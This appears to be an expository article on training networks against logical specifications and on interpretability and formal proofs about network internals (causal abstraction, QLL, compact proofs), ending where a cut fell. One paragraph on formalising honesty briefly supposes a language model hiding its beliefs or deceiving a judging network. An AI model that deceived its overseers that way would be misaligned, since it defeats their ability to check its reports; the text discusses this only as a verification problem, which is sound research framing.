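Networks trained only on examples often violate even properties that are easy to state. Training reduces a measure of the network's error called the loss, and researchers can add a term to the loss that measures how badly the network violates a formula expressing the property. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning formulas into such terms.

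Suppose a network sees a stop sign and gives "stop" a score of 2.0, "yield" 3.0 and "speed limit" 1.5. The property is that "stop" scores at least as high as each of the other two. Subtracting the score for "stop" from each of the others gives a shortfall of 1.0 for "yield" and −0.5 for "speed limit". A positive shortfall means the comparison fails. If training raises the score for "stop" to 3.2 and the other scores stay the same, the shortfalls become −0.2 and −1.7, so the property holds.

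The logic also needs a rule for "and", to combine two shortfalls a and b into one loss:

| Rule for "and" | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace negative shortfalls by 0, then add | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Take the larger shortfall | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)), with p = 1 | 1.20 | 0.001 |
| The same formula with p = 5 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

The top rule comes from DL2, an early differentiable logic. Its loss becomes flat as soon as the property holds, however narrowly, so training gets no signal to widen the margin. This also weakens training for robustness, which repeatedly searches for a small change to the picture that raises the loss. The search follows the slope of the loss, so it has no direction to follow where the loss is flat.

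Taking the larger shortfall has a different fault, which is that only one comparison affects the loss at a time. Before training, it is the comparison with "yield", and the comparison with "speed limit" has no effect until its shortfall becomes the larger one.

### What quantitative linear logic repairs

The formula in the last two rows of the table comes from quantitative linear logic (QLL), which *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) develops as a foundation for this kind of training. In QLL, both comparisons always affect the loss. With p = 1 and the original scores, a small change in the "yield" shortfall has 82 per cent of the influence on the loss, and one in the "speed limit" shortfall has 18 per cent. As p increases, the result approaches the larger shortfall.

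Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no rule for "and" can meet three conditions at once: both parts always count, the grouping of several parts makes no difference, and "A and A" has the same value as "A". They gave up the condition on grouping, while QLL gives up the one on repetition, since combining a shortfall with itself adds (log 2)/p. The same softening explains why the loss with p = 1 is still slightly above 0 after training, although both comparisons hold.

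DL2 came with a theorem that a network satisfies the formula exactly when the loss is 0. Capucci and colleagues object that in practice the loss never reaches exactly 0, and that the theorem does not explain why lowering it should help. They prove instead that every value of a QLL loss corresponds to a degree to which the formula is satisfied. Their theorem covers only propositional formulas, which cannot express "for every nearby picture".

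Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained small networks with eight methods and then tried to prove properties of them with Marabou. The hardest test on handwritten digits allowed changes of up to 0.2 in each pixel value. Networks trained with Gödel logic, which takes the smaller of two truth values for "and", looked safe in this test because the first attack on them was weak. That attack used Gödel logic to search for counterexamples and failed on 94.7 per cent of the pictures. An attack using quantitative linear logic failed on only 0.3 per cent, and Marabou could not prove the property for any picture.

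With QLL training, Marabou proved the property for 46 per cent of the pictures it was given, compared with 10.4 per cent for DL2 and none for the other methods. Accuracy with QLL was 96.1 per cent, about one percentage point lower than with DL2. These figures are averages over five training runs, and QLL's results varied widely between runs. Flinkow and colleagues admit that they cannot fully explain QLL's advantage and that their tests do not reflect real applications.

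A better loss helps a network satisfy a formula, but does not bring the formula closer to what people want. In another experiment, networks had to recognise which three faces of a die were visible in a photograph. The property was that exactly one face of each opposite pair is visible. This is true of every die, and stating it does not require describing what the spots look like. But a network that outputs 1, 2 and 3 for every photograph also satisfies it.

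### Requirements with no accepted formula

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives a general argument for continuing this work. It compares systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods on their reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL). It cites a 2026 paper by Barman and colleagues for the claim that any system that generalises from the meaning of what it has stored inevitably forgets some things and falsely recalls others, and concludes from this that "symbolic approaches to assurances will remain essential".

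One example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a neural network proposes steps and Lean guarantees that the proof is correct. Other systems restrict a language model to text that fits a given grammar.

If neural networks inevitably make such errors, it makes sense to have something else check their work. But each of these examples already had an accepted formal statement to check against, such as a theorem in Lean or the rules of a grammar. The argument is a reason to want a symbolic check, but it provides no method for writing one when a requirement lacks such a statement, such as the requirement that a sentence be honest as well as grammatical.

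Honesty is hard to specify formally. Requiring everything a language model outputs to be true would take a formula for the truth of any sentence, which is much harder to write than one for stop signs, and would count honest mistakes as lies. One could train a second network to judge honesty, but then an answer that deceived that network would satisfy the specification. Proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI face a similar difficulty because they call for proofs that an AI system will not cause harm, and such proofs need a formal definition of harm.

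Parts of honesty can be formalised. If a coding agent reports that all tests passed, a program can compare the report with the record of the tests. Most statements have no such record. A more general definition is that a model never asserts what it believes to be false, but this requires a formula for what the model believes. If a model can hide its beliefs, that formula would have to refer to the network's internals as well as its inputs and outputs, and something in those internals would have to represent a belief.

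## Does a network contain anything a specification can name?

Hoare's invariant for the division program, x = q·y + r, refers to variables that the programmer created and named. A unit in a trained network has only an address, such as unit 2,760 of layer 28, and may not correspond to anything like a remainder or a belief.

### Symbols and subsymbols

Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about this long before networks could generate conversation. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs structured symbols. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, a property they called systematicity. In a symbol system this needs no further explanation, because the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in different positions. A network with one unit per thought could have a unit for the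 first thought and none for the second.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a symbol system. *Systematicity redux* presents their challenge as a dilemma: a network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing symbols is not an alternative to a symbolic theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that networks can have structured representations, and that researchers had made many attempts to build such representations.

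Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, expected units to stand for something finer than concepts. A network typically has a pattern of activity over many units where a symbolic program has one symbol, and Smolensky called the activities of these units subsymbols. The connections act as soft constraints, so one can outweigh another. At a coarser level of description, the network may appear to follow hard rules, but its behaviour will typically deviate from them. McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a draft comment on Smolensky's paper, found such a level between symbols and neurons "plausible enough to be worth exploring".

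Both sides assumed that a network's states represent something. Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked that subsymbolic theories only "slice them thinner". The two sides disagreed about how exact a symbolic description can be, which matters for a specification. If a network implements a symbol system, as Newell and Simon's hypothesis suggests any intelligent machine does, a statement about its symbols can be true without exception and might be provable. If Smolensky is right, the statement is true only within some tolerance and cannot be proved exactly.

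In 1988 Smolensky thought it far from clear that networks had enough power for high-level tasks. Networks now prove theorems and write software, but that success does not show which description fits them, so researchers have to look inside them to find out.

### An algorithm recovered from weights

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network with a single transformer block that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. Given 100 and 20, for example, it returns 7. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, describe the algorithm that Nanda's group found in its weights:

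1. Represent each input a by the numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. Do this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Combine the two inputs by trigonometric identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, add up the five values of cos(w(a + b − c)), and return the c with the largest total.

Angles suit this task because a full turn returns to the starting point, just as adding 113 leaves a remainder unchanged. For the right answer, all five cosines are 1, so the total is 5. A single value of k would barely separate right answers from wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1, but over all five values it scores about 1.4 out of 5.

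This network therefore has intermediate values that a specification could name, such as cos(w(a + b)). Most people would have looked for different ones, such as digits and carries.

### More concepts than units

A network may also represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Two units can represent three concepts in this way:

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
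|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a ReLU can set the negative values to 0. When A and B are present together, their activations sum to 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each measure only 0.5. The scheme works well when the concepts seldom occur together.

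Neither unit has a meaning on its own here. If unit 1 is at −0.5, the concept may be B or C. A specification could still name A as a direction, which is a weighted combination of units.

Superposition became the leading explanation for units that respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand. Many researchers turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a long list. They treat these directions as features. A property defined using these features depends on both networks, and the usual summary scores for sparse autoencoders often cannot show whether a feature reflects anything the first network learned.

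### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions using neurons can be as sparse as those using autoencoder features.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata also retrained the kind of image network that had seemed most tangled, with ordinary improvements to its design. At least 99 per cent of the neurons in the new network's last layer were easy to interpret,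 compared with almost none in the original's.

Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This growth is easy to understand, but a specification that defined the neuron's variable as "the text contains iy" would be wrong.

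A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how well short descriptions predict what neurons do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the parts of the model they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

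A 95 per cent success rate is very good for a label but much too low for a variable in an invariant, because Floyd's induction works only if every step is right every time.

The number of neurons is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or piece of a word to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9 per cent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an explanation of one step of the largest model would involve about 286,000 neurons.

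Researchers also disagree about what a neuron's label should describe. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently respond to other concepts too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

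One of their examples is unit 2,760 of layer 28 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The text that makes the unit fire is a mix of computer security and the Bible, but the unit has one simple effect. An automatic description of when it fires does not mention "John". A specification could label the unit by what makes it fire or by its effect, but those labels describe different things, and neither refers to a particular person called John.

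The choice of tool also matters. Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' contributions with the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts are present partway through a model's calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy data had distorted the J-lens and that their improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So they carry information about harmfulness but do not define it.

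Neurons may also be the wrong place to look for some variables. A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition in the neurons but something like it in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression. If Linsefors is right, a specification could name single neurons where the network computes something, but would have to name directions in the stream for what one layer passes to the next.

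All this is good evidence that neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but weaker evidence that they have sharp definitions. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike those in training. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations.

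### Programs into weights, and weights into programs

If a network is compiled from a program that a person wrote, nobody has to guess what its units mean, because the origin of each part is known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns the program into transformer weights. Typical programs are small, such as counting how often each symbol occurs, sorting, or checking that brackets match.

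Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so researchers can train a new transformer to carry out the same steps as the compiled one, which gives it more natural weights. Tan and colleagues tried this on 30 further programs and kept only the eight results that passed their check. Such networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because the right answer is known in advance. For real transformers, Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct answer.

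Work in the reverse direction, from weights to a program, is older. In the early 1990s researchers extracted if-then rules from networks with perhaps a few dozen units. Suppose a unit receives three inputs, each 0 or 1, gives each a weight of 1, and switches on when the total exceeds 1.5. It implements the rule "at least two of these three conditions hold". If a trained unit's weights are nearly equal, the rule may still describe it well.

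For recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, the natural thing to extract is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states like the traffic-light controller. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted automata with a method that tests whether the network accepts particular strings, builds an automaton that fits the results, and searches for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. Each such string either leads to a better automaton or reveals an error in the network. They used the method on simple formal languages, many of which need only a few states.

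In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT presented a system that converts small recurrent networks into Python programs. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Nobody has turned a whole language model, which can have trillions of weights, into a readable program.

### Causal abstraction

A program can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them, just as bubble sort and merge sort produce the same outputs by different steps. Causal abstraction therefore also tests the program's intermediate variables. An experimenter changes one of these variables in the program, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether their outputs match.

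Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The program takes two truth values, p and q, stores them in variables V₁ and V₂, and returns "V₁ and V₂". The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for true and 0 for false:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

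output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

An output above 0 means true. The network gets all four cases right:

| x₁ | x₂ | H₁ | H₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The obvious way to match the network to the program, H₁ with V₁ and H₂ with V₂, is wrong. If we run the program with p false and q true, but give V₁ the value it has when p and q are both true, then V₁ and V₂ are both true and the program returns true. If we make the same change in the network, H₂ keeps its value of 0.94 from the run on 0 and 1, and H₁ takes its value of 0.60 from the run on 1 and 1. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false, so the network disagrees with the program.

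Geiger and colleagues then rotate the two activations by 20 degrees to get new variables:

Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂

Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂

Working these out gives Y₁ = x₁ and Y₂ = x₂. Repeating the experiment with Y₁ in place of H₁ sets both Y₁ and Y₂ to 1. Converting back gives H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, so the network now agrees with the program. The network did contain the program's variables, but neither was in a single unit.

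This test resembles McCarthy's diagram for a correct compiler, in which two routes must end at the same point. Here, intervening on the network and then translating the result into symbols must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the program.

Exact agreement is rare, so researchers report the proportion of swaps on which the network and the program agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes such approximate agreement as the practical aim for large networks. But a high score can be misleading. In the example, there are 32 ways to swap a single unit's value between two runs of the network, and the wrong guess passes 30 of them, or 94 per cent.

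For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues find the rotation by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. They trained one network to take four items w, x, y and z, and to report whether "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. They found two variables, one for each comparison, that passed every swap. These variables could not be split into representations of the separate items. This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network computes the symbolic program's intermediate steps.

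*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes how researchers applied causal abstraction to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. They found simple true-or-false variables in the model that stayed reliable when the inputs and their context changed. They tested these variables on one narrow task, so the result doesn't describe the whole model.

### Axioms for a valid interpretation

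Causal abstraction usually judges a program by its effect on the final answer. Palumbo and colleagues also wanted to compare every step along the way. An analyst cuts the network and the proposed program into the same number of steps and supplies two maps for each cut. One turns activations into symbols, and the other turns symbols back into activations. The program must then meet four conditions:

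| | Internal states match | Final answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| All steps up to a cut | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| One step alone | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

To compare internal states, the analyst runs the network up to the cut, translates its activations into symbols and checks them against the program. To test replaceability, the analyst translates the program's result into activations, substitutes them for the network's own and runs the rest of the network. Each condition may fail with probability at most ε on inputs from a stated distribution. The upper row is needed because small errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the whole could be wrong up to 40 per cent of the time.

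Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a transformer trained to solve a logical problem called 2-SAT. Each formula joins ten clauses with "and", and each clause joins two variables or their negations with "or", as in "p or not-q". The network has to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. A formula has at most five variables, so there are at most 32 assignments. The network has two blocks and, judging by its dimensions, roughly 400,000 weights. It was right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas.

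The first block works as a parser, gathering each clause's two halves at one position. In the second block, only 34 of 512 neurons matter, and strong activity in any one of them makes the network answer "satisfiable". Each responds to formulas satisfied by certain assignments of true and false. The network therefore solves the problem by brute force, trying the possible assignments and answering "satisfiable" if any works.

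For the parser, the program's clauses matched the network's on all 80,000 test formulas, which puts the error rate below 0.004 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound assumes that "p or q" and "q or p" count as the same clause. If the order matters, the error rate can be as high as 84.9 per cent.

The neurons were harder to describe. Palumbo and colleagues wrote one set of simple descriptions, in which a neuron fires if any choice on its list satisfies the formula. But for some neurons, an additional satisfying choice lowers the activity. They therefore also fitted decision trees, which can express such exceptions. These are the error rates, again as upper limits:

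| Failure | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The 34 neurons' states do not match | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The final answer changes | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The decision trees describe the neurons better, but the simple lists preserve the answer better. Anyone who wants to identify "the program" this network runs has to choose between them, and the axioms do not determine which to choose.

Both sets of descriptions also succeeded partly because of how symbols were mapped back to activations. A neuron counted as active if its activation was above 0.5, but the map set active neurons to 2. Without this boost, the answer changed on up to 13.5 per cent of formulas with the simple lists and 24.9 per cent with the decision trees.

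### What the tests leave undetermined

The analyst also chooses when two states count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues found a perfect match when they applied their axioms to the addition network, but for the middle step they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the error rate was 100 per cent. The network follows the trigonometric algorithm closely enough to give the right answers, but its intermediate numbers differ from those in the formulas, much as Smolensky predicted. This is true even though researchers understand this network's algorithm unusually well.

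Different explanations can also fit the same network perfectly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and six parts. It combines the parts with "exclusive or", which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The output always equals x₂. Part v₁ is a copy of x₂, v₂ is a copy of x₁, and v₄ is the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂:

| x₁ | x₂ | v₁ | v₂ | v₄ | v₂ and v₄ combined |
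|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

v₁ alone explains the output, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. The two circuits share no part, yet each matches the network on every input. Experiments on single parts do not help us choose between them, because flipping any of the six parts flips the output. Choosing v₁ because it is smaller would reflect a preference for short explanations rather than a discovery about the network.

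A variable can pass every swap and still have the wrong name. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". They found a variable that behaved perfectly as if it represented whether the first word implies the second. A closer look showed that it consisted of two representations, one for each word. Swapping in another pair of words also swaps in the relation between them, so passing the test did not establish whether the network had already worked out the relation or had only stored the information needed to work it out.

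Suppose researchers found a direction in a language model that passed every swap test for "the model believes this statement". The direction might encode the belief itself, or only the facts from which later layers will form it. A requirement that the model never assert what it believes to be false would forbid different behaviour in each case. In the agent programs that Dennis and Fisher verified, the programmer settled such questions by labelling the beliefs.

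Finally, these scores depend on the inputs used to measure them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines agreement under swaps relative to a probability distribution, as Palumbo and colleagues do for their error rates. An interpretation that fails on 0.29 per cent of random formulas could fail on every formula an opponent picks. A solver such as Z3 can prove properties of the recovered program for all formulas, but those proofs apply to the network only where the program and the network agree. Showing that they agree on every input in a region requires a proof about the network itself. Hadad and colleagues obtain such proofs for some circuits with a network verifier.

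## Proofs about internals: what has been shown and at what cost

Some facts about a network's internals are easy to state and prove. The toy network with output y = h₁ + h₂ has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Their inputs are negatives of each other, so h₁ and h₂ are never both positive.

This gives a short proof that y is at most 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit is then at most 1 and at least one is 0, so their sum is at most 1. Like one of Floyd's assertions, the fact about h₁ and h₂ holds between two steps of the calculation, and once proved, it can be used to reason about the last step.

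Such an assertion can remain true after the rest of the network changes. Suppose someone retrains only the last layer, and the output becomes 3h₁ + 2h₂. The two units are still never both positive, so the new output is at most 3. The units' ranges alone would only show that it is at most 5.

### Naming a hidden layer

VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the user name a hidden layer in a query:

```
(declare-network toy
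  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-hidden H real [2] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (> H[0] 0.0))
(assert (> H[1] 0.0))
```

This tests whether any input makes both hidden units positive. None does, so the internal fact holds. The quoted text is the layer's name in the network's file. Roy and colleagues suggest using such declarations to reason about attention or the encoding that one half of a network passes to the other.

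A verifier matches inputs and outputs to the network file by their order, so a user can name them anything, but it finds a hidden layer by its name in the file. A query about a hidden layer may therefore stop working if someone exports the network again under different names. The larger difficulty is finding a fact about the hidden layer worth stating.

### Assertions found by machine

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such facts automatically (*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). It checks only whether each ReLU unit is on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of 0. In the toy network, the pattern "h₁ on, h₂ off" occurs exactly when x₁ is greater than x₂. Gopinath and colleagues compare these patterns to the paths through an ordinary program, where each test determines which branch runs next.

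They tried this on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 units. They ran the network on 384,221 inputs and recorded which units were on for each. For each layer, they trained a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, to predict the network's advisory from the states of that layer's units. Any route through the tree that always led to the same advisory became a candidate property, and Reluplex tried to prove it for all inputs. If Reluplex found a counterexample, the program made the property's conditions stricter by specifying the states of more units.

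A proved pattern can divide a harder proof in two. If every input in a region produces the pattern, and the pattern guarantees the advisory, then every input in the region gets that advisory. One property requires the advisory "clear of conflict" for a certain range of distant aircraft. Reluplex took about 31 minutes to prove it directly. With a pattern in the fifth hidden layer, the first half of the proof took two minutes and the second took five.

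Reluplex had timed out after 12 hours on one property, and no single pattern covered all the inputs for it. Gopinath and colleagues used patterns to divide the region into smaller pieces and checked the pieces in parallel. The slowest job finished in 2 hours and 10 minutes, but comparing the two times overstates the method's advantage because many jobs ran at once.

The pattern behind the seven-minute proof fixes the states of 48 of the layer's 50 units. It is hard to imagine what concept the pattern could stand for, but the proof doesn't depend on there being one. An assertion about internals can therefore help a verifier even if people can't interpret it.

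People did learn something new from other patterns. The researchers worked out from one in the second hidden layer that when another aircraft is at a particular distance, direction and heading, the advisory is "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and that they had not known it.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

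In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by starting from a human explanation of how a network works. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs". Each proof consisted of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The longest proof runs the network on every input.

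The networks have a single attention head, which sets how much each of the four numbers contributes to the output. Gross and colleagues found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. Given 50, 48, 30 and 7, for example, the head puts about 92 per cent of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 48. The network then copies what it attends to, so 50 gets the highest score.

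Parts of this explanation made shorter proofs possible:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check the numbers two at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding up bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 34-million-operation proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If a list contains several smaller numbers, their combined effect can't be worse than repeating the most harmful one. A network that is right on the relevant lists with at most three different numbers is therefore right on the original list too. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

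Saving more computation reduces accuracy much more. To check the numbers two at a time, the program has to consider parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst about each. For example, suppose that the lead of the right answer is the sum of two parts, 10y and z − 10y, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The sum is always z, so the lead is never below −1. But the worst case is 0 for the first part, with y = 0, and −11 for the second, with y = 1. Adding them gives a bound of −11, which is too low because y can't be both 0 and 1. The trick in the table limits this loss of accuracy.

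Now suppose an analyst notices that the second part depends mostly on y. The analyst can move that part's average over z, which is −10y, into the first part. The parts become 0 and z, and their separate worst cases add up to −1, which is the true worst case of the sum. In the experiment, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

Gross and colleagues built 102 kinds of proof and found that shorter ones generally used more of the explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation, since a vague or inaccurate explanation will not support a short proof with a good guarantee.

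### Errors without an explanation

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proofs much further, because every approximation leaves an error and they did not know how the errors combine. A network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, or tables of weights, and a single simple pattern describes the final table of scores very well. But when the researchers approximated each matrix by a simple pattern before multiplying, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

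If a calculation adds up 100 errors of size 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the total will typically be around 0.1. A proof that uses only the size of the errors has to allow for a total of 1, in case they all have the same sign. Proving a tighter bound requires a reason why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists, and that this will be a problem in practice. Their networks had one layer and no ReLU units, and errors can grow further with each added layer.

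### Modular addition and permutations

Nanda's group had found cosines before and after the ReLU layer in its addition network, but had not worked out how the layer turns one set into the other. A follow-up, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), explained this for a network that adds a and b and returns the remainder after division by 59.

They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve. A standard way to estimate such an area is to fill it with thin rectangles and add them up, and each of the layer's 512 units supplies one rectangle. For each frequency k that the network uses, the exact area is

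∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and each unit has its own value of φ. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, so the area can serve as a score for c.

Yip and colleagues tried all inputs and found that the rectangles missed the true area by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. They then proved an upper limit on this error from the weights alone, in a time proportional to the number of units. The limit was between 48 and 70 per cent, or more than ten times the actual error. Any limit below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something, but these limits are far too loose to establish that the network adds correctly. The proof treats the curve as if it always changed at its steepest rate. It also ignores the fact that the excess where rectangles overlap partly makes up for gaps nearby, which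 Yip and colleagues did not know how to take into account with little computation.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to test rival explanations. Their networks receive two ways of rearranging five objects and return the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, which includes structure that both teams had missed.

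The proof uses an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It compares the right answer's lead in that network with the most that differences in the real network's scores could reduce it. If the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can take away at most 3, the real network must also be right. According to the explanation, the lead in the idealised network is the same for every input, so it only has to be calculated once.

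This proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It proved nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues examined those failures and found that many of the networks did depart from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the terms it requires. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent for any network.

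Swap experiments had been less able to distinguish a correct explanation from a wrong one. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that an earlier group had used to test its explanation, but on a network for which that explanation could not be true. The results still favored the explanation. A tight proof is much stronger evidence, since it could not succeed if the network differed greatly from the explanation. A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation, because translating the explanation into a proof may have discarded too much.

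All of these networks are small enough for a computer to try every input, so the researchers could check how good their bounds were. The tasks also have exact specifications, so no theory of the internals was needed to find out whether the networks could add or pick a maximum. The researchers were testing whether such a theory could reduce the computation needed for a proof. It did, but by at most a factor of three for the rearrangement networks, and the much larger savings for the maximum task came with weaker guarantees.

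### Circuits with a certificate

Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to prove that a circuit behaves like the network it comes from. To test a circuit, researchers keep its parts, fix the rest of the network at constant values such as 0, and check, usually on a sample of inputs, whether the output stays about the same. Hadad and colleagues wanted the result to hold for every input in a region, such as all pictures within a small distance of a given one.

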